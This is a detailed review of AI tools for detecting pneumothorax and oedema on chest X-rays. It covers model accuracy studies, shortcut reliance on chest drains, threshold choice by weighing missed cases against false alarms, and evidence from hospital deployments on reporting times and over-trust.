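Kale and Bajwa studied vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. The main commercial chatbots work this way, so a doctor can upload an X-ray to one and ask whether the lung has collapsed.

*Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Chetla, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined this question with the May 2024 release of GPT-4o and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 2,000 SIIM-ACR films, half of them with a pneumothorax. Both models were already old when the study appeared in December 2025. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on three newer models in October and November 2026,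 using 600 other films, again half with a pneumothorax.

| Model | Tested by | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chetla and colleagues | 57% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chetla and colleagues | 88% | 28% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gurram and colleagues | 62% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gurram and colleagues | 37% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gurram and colleagues | 41% | 97% |

The specificities for the three newer models are calculated from the published sensitivities and Youden indices, with a referral to a doctor counted as a correct "no". The two studies used different films and questions, so small differences between their results mean little.

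Gemini 2.5 Pro missed few cases, which is why Chetla and colleagues suggest it might suit triage, but it also labelled 80% of the films positive. On 1,000 films with 30 pneumothoraces, it would flag 26 of the 30, along with about 703 films without one. A flag would raise the chance of a pneumothorax only from 3% to 3.6%, and moving nearly three quarters of the films to the front of the queue would hardly speed up the urgent ones. The newer models raised far fewer false alarms, but even the most sensitive of the three missed 38% of the pneumothoraces.

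Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model of their own. One version output "absent" for all 100 pneumothorax films in a test. Only 54 questions in its first training stage named pneumothorax, and the correct answer to 80% of them was "absent". A later version, trained on many more pneumothorax films, detected 75% of the cases among the 600 films, with a specificity of 91%. Some of its training films came from the same source as the test films, which probably improved its results.

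Kale and Bajwa saw the same total failure in two publicly downloadable models. On 432 NIH films with a pneumothorax, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none, while MedGemma-4B detected 38% and Lingshu-7B 67%. The two failing models still produced fluent explanations. HuatuoGPT's often described the lungs as well expanded, and Qwen's described the sign of a pneumothorax and then reported it as absent. Neither rewording the question nor using full-size images helped Qwen, and a version of it ten times larger detected 4%.

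Kale and Bajwa tested whether the answers depended on the image by replacing each film with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. A model that uses the image should then change its answer. Some models also change their answers after trivial alterations, so the researchers slightly tilted and brightened the original film and subtracted the share of answers this changed from the share changed by the swap. Across all seven findings, the difference was 42 percentage points for MedGemma and 46 for Lingshu, but only 9 for HuatuoGPT and 8 for Qwen.

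Kale and Bajwa argue that the failing models represent the pneumothorax internally but suppress it in their answers. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal signals separated SIIM-ACR films with and without pneumothorax with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75. But on the NIH films, Qwen's own preference for "yes" over "no" had an AUC of only 0.59, so a better threshold would not have made its answers useful there. The classifier seemed to rely partly on drains. For Lingshu, its AUC on the NIH films fell from 0.79 to 0.60 when the researchers kept only pneumothoraces without a visible drain, though that comparison used only 92 such films and a model had labelled the drains.

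*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that received only the text answered 55% correctly, outscoring two systems that also received the X-ray. One of those two, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question, and it got the same questions right when a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50 to 73%.

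Longer answers can contain more errors. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports hallucination rates of about 71% on chest X-rays for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, measured by an automatic keyword check.

### Checks that expose a shortcut

The simplest check is to report sensitivity separately for pneumothoraces with and without a drain, at the threshold the hospital will use. A hospital running its own test should set a minimum number of cases without a drain, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the software finds 18 of 20 such cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 68 to 99%.

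Someone must first suspect that a subgroup matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, a radiologist can look through the errors for a pattern, or a program can cluster the films by the network's internal features and compare error rates. When they tried the last method on the NIH pneumothorax films, drains appeared on 17% of the films in the cluster with many errors and on 84% in the cluster with few. The method did not separate the subgroups on bone X-rays.

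*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that breaking results down by age, sex or ward cannot reveal a weakness linked to a characteristic missing from the records. The rotated patients in Tokyo, whose pneumothoraces the software missed more often, are a likely example, since few hospitals record rotation. Clustering may not find such groups either, because training tends to make a network discard irrelevant differences between images.

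A second check is to hide or remove the suspected cue. If the score drops when a tester covers the drain but leaves the pneumothorax visible, the software was probably using the drain. The patch itself can affect the score, so the tester should also cover an equal area elsewhere and compare the two results. The reverse test removes the pneumothorax and keeps the drain. *RadEdit* (2023) describes an image editor that can do this, whereas an earlier editor also erased the drain. If the software still reports a pneumothorax on the edited film, it is relying on the drain or something else that remains.

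Edited films need checking by a radiologist. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), 93 to 96% of the edits that added or removed pneumothorax or oedema were valid. Gurram and colleagues used a different tool to remove abnormalities from several kinds of medical image, but specialists could still see the abnormality on 16 of 36 edited images. On the 20 images that the specialists accepted, nine commercial models still reported the abnormality 43% of the time. Gurram and colleagues warn that filling in the outlined area may not remove every sign of a pneumothorax, and they left diffuse findings on chest X-rays out of their main test.

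Swapping in another patient's film avoids editing the image, but a single swap is hard to interpret because everything else about the patient changes along with the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore made two swaps, one to a film with the opposite correct answer and one to a film with the same correct answer. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers after the first swap and 22% after the second, so it was responding at least partly to the finding. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% and 14%, so its answers hardly depended on the finding.

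Even this pair of swaps can miss the drain shortcut. If a clear film without a drain replaces a film with a pneumothorax and a drain, a program that detects only drains will correctly change its answer from "yes" to "no". Kale and Bajwa matched their swapped films by the direction of the X-ray beam but not by drains. A stricter test would replace a film of an untreated pneumothorax with a clear film that shows a drain, because the same program would get both films wrong.

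## How many missed cases can be tolerated

The acceptable number of misses depends on how much harm each one does. A missed pneumothorax may heal without anyone noticing, or it may stop the heart within minutes. The evidence on how often each outcome occurs comes mostly from studies that did not use detection software, in which doctors overlooked a pneumothorax or knowingly left a small one undrained.

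### When doctors miss a pneumothorax

The most direct evidence comes from a small, old study. *Risk factors for the misdiagnosis of pneumothorax in the intensive care unit* (1991) covers 464 admissions to one medical unit over a year. Twenty-eight patients developed a pneumothorax, and doctors initially misdiagnosed nine of them. Three of those nine had a tension pneumothorax, compared with one of the 19 whom doctors diagnosed at once.

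With so few patients, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The misdiagnosed patients were also more often on a ventilator, which makes tension more likely whether or not anyone spots the pneumothorax. And the study could count only the cases that somebody eventually found, so it left out small ones that healed unnoticed, which makes misses look more dangerous than they are.

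*Iatrogenic pneumothorax related to mechanical ventilation* (Hsu and Sun, 2014) reports that 30 to 97% of pneumothoraces in ventilated patients progress to tension pneumothorax. That range comes from five studies dating from 1974 to 1985, when ventilators typically delivered larger breaths than they do now.

Death rates are also hard to interpret. Roberts and colleagues cite a cohort of ventilated patients in which those with a tension pneumothorax had about 38 times the risk of death of those without one, after adjustment for other differences. In *Incidence, risk factors and outcome of barotrauma* (2004), 51.4% of patients with barotrauma died, against 39.2% of controls. Severe lung disease makes both an air leak and death more likely, so the leak may not account for the whole difference. Both studies compare patients with and without the complication, so neither measures how many deaths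 earlier detection would have prevented.

### Leaving small pneumothoraces undrained

Doctors call a pneumothorax "occult" if CT shows it but nobody had suspected it from the physical examination or chest X-ray. Such cases resemble the small ones that software misses, and they are common after injuries. The review *The occult pneumothorax* reports that trauma teams who read supine films on the spot may miss up to 76% of all pneumothoraces.

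*OPTICC* (Clements, Sirois and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 142 ventilated trauma patients with an occult pneumothorax to an immediate chest drain or to observation. The main outcome was respiratory distress, which included an urgent drain, a sudden rise in oxygen needs, or turning the patient face down. It occurred in 38% of the 75 observed patients and 25% of the 67 with drains. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial had only a 38% chance of detecting a real difference, so it does not show that observation is equally safe.

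About a quarter of the observed patients eventually received a drain, and about 40% of those on a ventilator for more than five days did. Only 6% needed one urgently. Of the patients assigned to immediate drainage, 23% had complications or a drain that did not work properly.

*Conservative management of occult pneumothorax in mechanically ventilated patients* (Smith, Secombe and Aromataris) gives the reasons for the later drains, using data on 69 of the observed patients. Of 18 later drains, two were for tension, five were for a pneumothorax that had grown, and 11 were for reasons unrelated to the pneumothorax. Across the review's 12 studies, which cover 354 patients, tension developed in 2.8% of observed patients. Complications affected 19.5% of patients with a preventive drain and 5.8% of those without.

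Drains do harm mainly when they are misplaced. *How Often Are ICU Chest Tubes Malpositioned?* (Pierson) describes a study from a surgical intensive care unit in Paris in which CT showed 21% of drains in a fissure between lobes of the lung and another 9% inside the lung tissue.

Size helps to predict which patients can do without a drain. *Observing pneumothoraces* (Bou Zein Eddine, Boyle and colleagues, 2019) tested the 35-millimetre limit that Nakamura and colleagues later used in Tokyo. Observation failed in 25 of 272 patients (9%) with a pneumothorax up to that size and in 7 of 17 (41%) with a larger one, but the study excluded everyone on a ventilator. An earlier study, *Pneumothoraces on Computed Tomography Scan* (Cropano, Mesar and colleagues), included 27 ventilated patients below the limit. None of them was among the six patients whose pneumothorax grew enough to need a drain, but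 with only 27 patients, the true failure rate could be as high as 13%.

The Western Trauma Association, a society of trauma surgeons, published its advice in *Evaluation and management of traumatic pneumothorax* (de Moya, Brasel and colleagues, 2021). *Perioperative Management Strategies for Fracture Surgery in Patients With Traumatic Pneumothorax* summarises that advice as saying that doctors can observe a stable patient with a pneumothorax of up to 35 millimetres on CT, whether or not the patient is on a ventilator. It also cites a cohort in which observation succeeded in about 90% of 62 ventilated patients.

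Hsu and Sun, by contrast, advise a drain for most ventilated patients with a pneumothorax. They and the surgeons disagree partly because they consider different patients. The surgeons treat injured people, many of whom had healthy lungs before the accident. Hsu and Sun write about lungs that rupture during ventilation, usually because ARDS, pneumonia or emphysema had already damaged them. An intensive care unit may have both kinds of patient, and trauma trials may understate the risk to those with ARDS.

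A pneumothorax missed by the software also differs from those observed in these trials, because the doctors knew about those. Clements and colleagues recommend observation only for stable patients on short-term ventilation, and only where staff can insert a drain immediately. If the software and the doctors both miss a pneumothorax, nobody is watching for it to grow, and someone may raise the ventilator pressure without knowing the risk.

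### The odds at which a flag is worth raising

A simple rule connects these harms to the operating threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a film shows a pneumothorax, *F* the harm of a false alarm, and *M* the harm of a miss, meaning the extra harm to a patient because the software raised no flag. Flagging the film does harm only if there is no pneumothorax, so its average harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving it unflagged does harm only if there is one, so its average harm is *p* × *M*. Flagging is better when

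*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *M* gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds of a pneumothorax. The software should therefore raise a flag when the odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. As a probability, the threshold is *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a hospital considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

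The harm of a false alarm depends on what staff do in response. A second look at the film takes a minute or two, while an unnecessary drain can injure the patient. Hsu and Sun warn that inserting a drain into an emphysema bulla mistaken for a pneumothorax on the X-ray can be catastrophic, because it can open a channel between the lung and the pleural space. If a hospital considered a miss only three times as bad as an unnecessary drain, its doctors should insert a drain only if the probability of a pneumothorax exceeded 25%.

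A missed case does more harm to a patient who will spend another week on a ventilator than to one who can report breathlessness. Under the rule, the threshold should therefore be lower for ventilated patients, which is not possible with a product that has one fixed threshold.

Doctors disagree about how to weigh these harms. Smith and colleagues cite a British survey in which the use of preventive drains for ventilated patients with an occult pneumothorax ranged from 28% to 100% across specialties. A hospital that adopts a manufacturer's threshold also accepts its balance between missed cases and false alarms, often without discussing it.

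Because the software's score is usually not a true probability, a hospital often cannot apply the rule to single films. It can instead compare settings by counting their results on a large set of films. The standard measure is net benefit:

Net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × (*F* / *M*)

*N* is the number of films. Each detected case adds 1, and each false alarm subtracts a fraction of 1. If missing a pneumothorax is as bad as 50 false alarms, each false alarm subtracts 1/50. Software that never flags a film has a net benefit of zero, so a tool with a negative net benefit is worse than no tool.

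### One hypothetical unit

Suppose an intensive care unit takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a new pneumothorax, 30 of them large and 70 small. The table applies the Tokyo study's sensitivity of 97.4% for pneumothoraces over 35 millimetres and 44.9% for smaller ones, and its specificity of 94.3%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pneumothorax | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Small pneumothorax | 31 | 39 | 70 |
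| No pneumothorax | 564 | 9,336 | 9,900 |
| All films | 624 | 9,376 | 10,000 |

Only about one flag in ten is correct. The negative predictive value is 99.6%, barely above the 99% that software would reach if it never raised a flag. Such software would also classify more films correctly than the real tool, 99% against 94%, while missing all 100 cases.

If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the tool's 564 false alarms offset about 11 of the 60 cases it detects, making it as useful as a tool that detects 49 cases with no false alarms. It raises 9.4 false alarms for every case it detects, so it is better than no tool only if a miss is more than 9.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

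The hospital could also treat every film as flagged and have someone check it immediately. If the check is perfect, this would find the other 40 cases but add 9,336 false alarms, or 233 for each extra case found. Checking every film is therefore better than relying on the flags if a miss is more than 233 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes up one minute of a doctor's time, 233 of them take about four hours, which some hospitals might accept to find one more pneumothorax in a ventilated patient.

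The harm that the 40 misses would do is much less certain. About one of the 40 would progress to tension pneumothorax at the rate seen in patients whom doctors knowingly observed (2.8%), and about 13 would at the rate seen in the misdiagnosed patients in the 1991 study (three out of nine). The lower figure is probably too low for a mixed unit, because the observed patients had injuries and their doctors knew about the pneumothorax. The higher figure is probably too high, because the 1991 study left out misses that nobody ever discovered. Hospitals therefore have little evidence for estimating how many deaths a given miss rate would cause.

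The counts in the table are also uncertain, because Nakamura and colleagues tested each side of the chest separately and a film shows both. If false alarms on the two sides were independent, about 11% of films without a pneumothorax would have at least one. There would then be about 1,100 false alarms instead of 564, and only one flag in 19 would be correct. The true number of false alarms probably lies between the two, because a patient with loose skin on one side is likely to have it on the other.

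At the lower end of the confidence interval for large pneumothoraces, the software would miss five of the 30 instead of one.

The hypothetical unit counts only new pneumothoraces, while 50 of the 114 in Tokyo already had a drain. Including these cases does not seem to have inflated the results, since the software found a similar share of pneumothoraces with a drain (34 of 50, or 68%) and without one (42 of 64, or 66%).

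### What a stricter threshold costs

*Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues, 2023) gives results at five thresholds for AI-Rad Companion, made by Siemens Healthineers, on films of 499 consecutive patients, 10 of whom had a pneumothorax. The software gives each finding a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the manufacturer has set it to display only findings that score 6 or more. In the table, the false alarms for scores of 7 and above are calculated from the published predictive values.

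| Lowest score that counts as a flag | Pneumothoraces found | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (preset) | 7 of 10 | 23 | 23% | 99% |
| 7 | 6 of 10 | 16 | 27% | 99% |
| 8 | 5 of 10 | 15 | 25% | 99% |
| 9 | 4 of 10 | 9 | 31% | 99% |
| 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 | 30% | 99% |

Sensitivity falls from 70% to 30%, but the negative predictive value, rounded to the nearest whole percent, stays the same. A hospital that looked only at the negative predictive value could unknowingly choose the setting that misses the most cases.

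The strictest setting removes 16 of the 23 false alarms but loses four of the seven detected cases, and seven of the ten remaining flags are still false. Lowering the minimum score from 7 to the preset of 6 detects one more pneumothorax and adds seven false alarms, so the preset is the best of the five settings for any hospital that considers a miss more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. A lower setting might be better still, but the software does not display the scores needed to find out.

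With 10 cases, each patient changes sensitivity by 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the preset's 70% sensitivity runs from 35 to 93%. AI-Rad analyses only films taken from back to front, normally with the patient upright, so these numbers do not apply to supine films.

In routine reporting, the radiologists also found 7 of the 10 pneumothoraces, with only two false alarms. Using their reports and the software together could find all 10 if each missed different cases, but would find no more than either alone if both missed the same three.

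### Triage, reading aids and unread films

With a triage tool, a miss only delays the reading. In the hypothetical unit, the software flags about 6% of films. In a queue of 50, about three would move to the front, so a missed pneumothorax would move back at most about three places. That small delay is worth accepting if 29 of the 30 large pneumothoraces reach the radiologist sooner.

This depends on staff reading the unflagged films as promptly as before. If the night team starts leaving them until morning, the software is in effect clearing them for several hours, and the hospital has to judge its misses by the standard for software that clears films. Limiting how long an unflagged film may wait would protect patients better than requiring a few more percentage points of sensitivity.

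False alarms matter more when the alert goes directly to the bedside team. A unit that takes 30 X-rays a day would reach 10,000 in 11 months. Its staff would receive about two flags a day, but only one every five or six days would be real. That may be bearable if each check is quick, although frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones.

A flag alone does not justify inserting a drain. If staff in the hypothetical unit drained every flagged patient, 564 people without a pneumothorax would receive a drain. At the 19.5% complication rate that Smith and colleagues found, about 110 of them would have a complication.

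For a reading aid, the important misses are the cases that both the software and the doctor miss. In the invented example below, a doctor and a program are tested on the same 100 pneumothoraces.

| | Software finds it | Software misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds it | 50 | 15 |
| Doctor misses it | 10 | 25 |

Of 100 pneumothoraces, the doctor alone finds 65 and the software alone finds 60. If their errors were independent, the software would miss 40% of the 35 cases the doctor misses, so both would miss only 14. In the example both miss 25, because a pneumothorax that is faint on the film is hard for both the doctor and the software to detect. Together they find at most 75.

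Together they find 75 only if the doctor accepts every correct mark and keeps every correct finding that the software left unmarked. Suppose the doctor dismisses 5 of the 10 marks on cases that only the software found, and drops 5 of the 15 correct suspicions that the software didn't mark. The total is then 65, the same as the doctor finds without the software. A hospital choosing a reading aid should therefore ask how many of its own doctors' misses the software would find (10 of 35 in the example), and how often doctors give up a correct finding when no mark appears.

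The Tokyo results suggest that specialists and the software often miss the same pneumothoraces. The specialists missed 34.4% without help, and the software missed 39.0%. If the errors had been independent and the specialists had accepted every correct mark on the heatmap, they would have missed about 13% with its help, but they missed 32.0%.

Software that clears films without a human reading them needs the strictest limit on missed cases. Suppose a hospital will accept no more than one missed large pneumothorax in 10,000 films. If 30 of those films show a large pneumothorax, the software needs a sensitivity of at least 96.7%. The Tokyo estimate of 97.4% is just above this minimum, but its confidence interval extends far below it. To show with 95% confidence that a product meets the minimum, a tester would need at least 89 films with large pneumothoraces, and with only 89 the software would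 have to detect every one.

The hospital would also have to accept the 39 missed small pneumothoraces. This is easier to defend for patients who breathe for themselves, since they provide most of the evidence for the 35-millimetre limit. About 40% of patients on long-term ventilation in the Canadian trial eventually needed a drain, so there is little basis for leaving such patients' films unread. The Western Trauma Association's limit can help a hospital define which pneumothoraces its software must not miss, but it is a rule for deciding on drains, not a target for software.

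None of these uses applies to a patient with signs of tension pneumothorax. Roberts and colleagues cite a study that linked waiting for a chest X-ray to more deaths among ventilated patients.

### Why oedema needs a different kind of limit

A single limit on missed cases makes less sense for pulmonary oedema than for pneumothorax, because the grade of oedema and its trend matter more than whether it is present. Doctors also adjust treatment repeatedly, so a slightly wrong grade matters less if the next day's grade corrects it.

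The threshold rule still applies to each decision, but the threshold can differ greatly between patients with the same X-ray, so a fixed "oedema" flag cannot be right for all of them. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance of oedema. In a patient with septic shock, a doctor might consider an unnecessary diuretic twice as harmful as a delay in giving a necessary one. The threshold is then 67%, so the doctor should hold off. In a patient with known heart failure and a normal blood pressure, the delay might be four times as harmful as the unnecessary dose. The threshold is then 20%, so treatment makes sense.

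For a single film, a hospital could limit how often the software is wrong by two grades or more, counting overestimates and underestimates separately. To follow a patient over time, the hospital needs to know how much the software's readings vary when the lungs have not changed. If random errors have a standard deviation of *s* and are independent from one film to the next, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. About 95% of the differences in an unchanged patient will be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or roughly 2.8 × *s*. On a 48-point scale with a standard deviation of 3 points, a change of less than about 8 points could easily be random error.

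A constant error has the opposite effect. Software that always reads 5 points too high is wrong on every film but tracks changes accurately, because the error cancels out when a doctor subtracts one reading from the next. A product can therefore be good enough to follow a patient's progress but not to decide on the first dose of a diuretic, or the reverse.

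## From alert to treatment: what happens when clinicians use the tool

A correct flag helps a patient only if somebody sees it, confirms the finding and treats the patient sooner than they would have without the software. Most studies of these tools in daily use measure only the time until the radiologist reports the film. Few measure the time until the patient gets a drain, and there is hardly any evidence on whether the tools improve patient outcomes.

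### The path of an alert

University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center in Ohio began using Critical Care Suite, a GE HealthCare product, in 2020. GE licensed the pneumothorax detector from the University of California, San Francisco, where Taylor and colleagues had developed it. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool in the Detection and Management* (Hunter, Pierce and colleagues, 2023) describes how the suite works on a portable X-ray machine. Three programs check that the image is suitable, and a fourth looks for a pneumothorax. The image then goes to the hospital's archive and, if suspicious, is flagged in the radiologists' reading list. A radiologist opens it, decides whether the flag is right and contacts the team caring for the patient, who decide whether to insert a drain.

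Hunter and colleagues give three examples, all patients with COVID-19. A routine film of a 23-year-old woman on her 16th day in intensive care showed a new pneumothorax of moderate size. The radiologist told her team within the hour, and they inserted a drain. A 61-year-old man already had drains on both sides when the software flagged his film. The radiologist saw that both pneumothoraces had grown, and he had surgery two days later. The third patient, a 76-year-old woman, had small pneumothoraces at the top of both lungs and also received a drain.

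Both women later died, one after septic shock and the other after shock and severe bleeding. The team chose these cases from its archive as successes, so they cannot show what would have happened without the flags. In the man's case, everyone already knew about the pneumothoraces, and it was the radiologist who reported that they had grown.

Other hospitals send the alert straight to the bedside. At National Taiwan University Hospital, the software takes about a minute to process a film and sends abnormal findings by text message, according to the hospital's protocol for a randomised trial.

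### The Cleveland deployment

AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in ‘real-world’ setting* summarises the results the Cleveland team published in *Academic Radiology*. Between August 2020 and April 2021, machines with the software took 12,728 portable films, and machines without it took 14,669 control films. Measured against the radiologists' final reports, the software had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. For moderate to large pneumothoraces, sensitivity was 89% and specificity 96%. When the radiologist confirmed a pneumothorax, the median time to a report was 100 minutes for films from machines with the software and 186 minutes for control films.

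An earlier conference abstract on the same deployment, Bera (2022), in *Real World Performance of a PACS Integrated Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm*, adds that the software flagged 1,402 films, and gives the sensitivity and specificity as 60.4% and 96.6%. These figures are enough to work out the rest. If *P* films showed a pneumothorax, then

0.604 × *P* + 0.034 × (12,728 − *P*) = 1,402

which gives a *P* of about 1,700. The table below is derived in this way and does not come from either publication. Apart from the 1,402, the 11,326 and the 12,728, its counts are approximate.

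| | Pneumothorax in the report | No pneumothorax in the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,030 | 375 | 1,402 |
| Not flagged | 670 | 10,650 | 11,326 |
| All films | 1,700 | 11,030 | 12,728 |

About 73% of the flags were correct, far more than the one in ten in the hypothetical unit described earlier, mainly because 13% of the Cleveland films showed a pneumothorax. Patients with a drain often have an X-ray every day, and each film that still shows some free air counts as another case, so many of the 1,030 correct flags probably marked pneumothoraces the staff already knew about. If only 3% of the films had shown a pneumothorax, about 35% of the flags would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

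The reference standard also favours the software. Radiologists could see the flag before they wrote their reports, so it may have swayed them in doubtful cases. The reports omit whatever the radiologists missed, so sensitivity would probably have been below 60% if measured against CT.

The time saving is hard to interpret because the two groups of films came from different mixes of departments. The hospital used both types of machine in intensive care, but also used those without the software on ordinary wards and in the emergency department. Emergency films may reach a radiologist sooner than intensive-care films, and ward films may take longer, so the time saving could be overestimated or underestimated. The abstract gives medians of 104 and 260 minutes, a much larger gap than in the published paper. However, the abstract compared only the flagged pneumothoraces with all those in the control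 group, and flagged ones tend to be larger and easier to see.

Part of the gain came from Cleveland's rule for night work. Between 5 pm and 8 am, the on-call resident read only films that the ordering doctor had marked urgent, and routine films waited. A flag put a film on the resident's list whatever its original priority. Among moderate to large pneumothoraces at night, the median time to a report was 148 minutes for flagged films and 345 minutes for routine ones. Bera counts 107 such pneumothoraces on films that doctors had ordered as routine. A flag is most useful in these cases because the doctor had not asked for an urgent reading. A hospital whose night staff already read every film could not expect the same benefit.

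Even so, half of the flagged films in that night-time comparison waited about two and a half hours or longer. A pneumothorax in a ventilated patient can become a tension pneumothorax much faster than that.

### Why unflagged films wait longer

An experienced radiologist reads a bedside film in a minute or two. In Munich, Rueckel and colleagues found that, without any software, supine films with a pneumothorax took a mean of an hour and a half to be reported, nearly all of it spent waiting to be read. A triage tool changes the order in which films are read, and unless it also speeds up the reading, each film it moves forward delays others.

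Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked out the effect with queueing theory. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, give the average wait of patients who have the disease as

*W* = *Se* × *W*₊ + (1 − *Se*) × *W*₋

Here *Se* is the sensitivity, *W*₊ is the average wait for flagged images, and *W*₋ is the average wait for unflagged ones. The second term covers the missed cases, which wait with the other unflagged images.

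If one radiologist takes ten minutes per image and is busy 80% of the time, the average wait without software is 40 minutes. With Cleveland's sensitivity, specificity and share of pneumothoraces, and if the radiologist interrupts other work for every flag, flagged films would wait about 1 minute and unflagged ones about 45. The average wait for patients with a pneumothorax would fall to 18 minutes, but only the six in ten whose films were flagged would be seen sooner. The other four in ten would wait about 5 minutes longer than without the software.

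The delay is this short only because the software flagged 11% of the films. If it flagged half of them, the unflagged ones would wait about 73 minutes.

A triage tool can save more time in a busier department. In the FDA paper, a tool with a sensitivity of 95% saves about 2 minutes when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time and about an hour when the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The hour looks too high, since the paper's own formula gives an average wait of only 40 minutes without the tool, but the saving does grow with workload.

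In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans at the University of Chicago. During working hours, the mean time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 69 to 47 minutes. At night and on weekends it fell from 45 to 42 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Images arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so flagged scans had fewer others to move ahead of at night. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The researchers also had to discard nearly a third of the scans because the hand-entered scan time was later than the report time.

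In earlier studies of clot-detection software, the median reporting time for incidental clots fell from more than five days to two and a half hours at one hospital but did not change significantly at another.

Software that flags one condition can delay patients with another. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates several triage tools that share one reading queue. Patients whose condition none of the tools targeted could wait longer, and an evaluation limited to the targeted conditions would miss this delay. In intensive care, a film showing a misplaced breathing tube or worsening oedema could wait behind several films falsely flagged for pneumothorax.

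### Drafted reports and triaged worklists

Some newer software drafts the whole report, which the radiologist then corrects. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied such a program in the 12 hospitals of Northwestern Medicine, an academic health system based in Chicago. The program uses the X-ray, an earlier X-ray and basic information about the patient, and usually produces a draft within three seconds. The study compared 11,980 reports written with a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without one. The mean time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

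Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. This is reassuring about routine findings but not about rare ones. In a separate part of the study, about one film in 3,000 showed an unexpected pneumothorax that needed action, so the 400 drafted reports in the review probably included none.

In that separate part, a program raised alerts by searching each draft for a pneumothorax, and tried to exclude small ones and those in patients who had just had chest surgery. The hospitals ran it as a silent trial, in which the software analyses current patients' images but the staff treating them do not see its output. Over 11 weeks, it flagged 78 of 97,651 films, about one a day. Of the 78, 56 showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's report, and 30 had led the radiologist to contact the clinical team.

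Huang and colleagues found 33 films with an unexpected pneumothorax that had prompted such a call. The program had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 73% (95% confidence interval about 54 to 87%). The radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain in eight of the nine films it missed.

The tool flagged the pneumothorax a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, and a radiologist called a median of 24.5 minutes after it. An alert could therefore typically save at most about 24 minutes, because somebody would still have to read the X-ray and make the call. For a few patients the saving would have been much greater. One went home from the emergency department with a large pneumothorax that the first reader had missed, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another was under investigation for pneumonia, and the team noticed the pneumothorax only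 when the patient's oxygen level dropped 11 hours after the X-ray.

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested AI triage and report drafting together at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported the same films with Lunit's software, which ranked them by urgency and supplied findings for the report. The median time from the start of the session to a finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical films, a category that includes pneumothorax, and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones.

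Reordering the films cannot shorten the wait for both groups, so most of the gain must have another cause. The software cut the median time spent on a film from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. If the eight radiologists shared the films equally, that saving would shorten the average wait by less than two hours, but the mean wait fell by 13 hours. The first session took place during routine work and probably included interruptions that the second did not. Only 28 films were critical and only 5 came from intensive care, so the study is weak evidence about a unit where most films are abnormal.

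### Over-trust and alarm fatigue

In the Singapore study, radiologists finished normal reports in a median of 12 seconds with the software, down from 2 minutes, partly because they had less to type. But radiologists also seem to spend less time looking at an X-ray when software has found nothing. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 chest X-rays, with the software's results visible for two months and hidden for another two. When the software detected no abnormality, they took 10.8 seconds per film with the result visible and 13.1 seconds with it hidden. Seeing the result made no difference to their speed when the software did detect an abnormality.

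Radiologists can reasonably spend less time on unflagged films if these are nearly always clear, but every finding the software misses is on one of them. In Cleveland, about one unflagged film in 17 showed a pneumothorax. Reading times alone cannot show whether the radiologists overlooked more findings.

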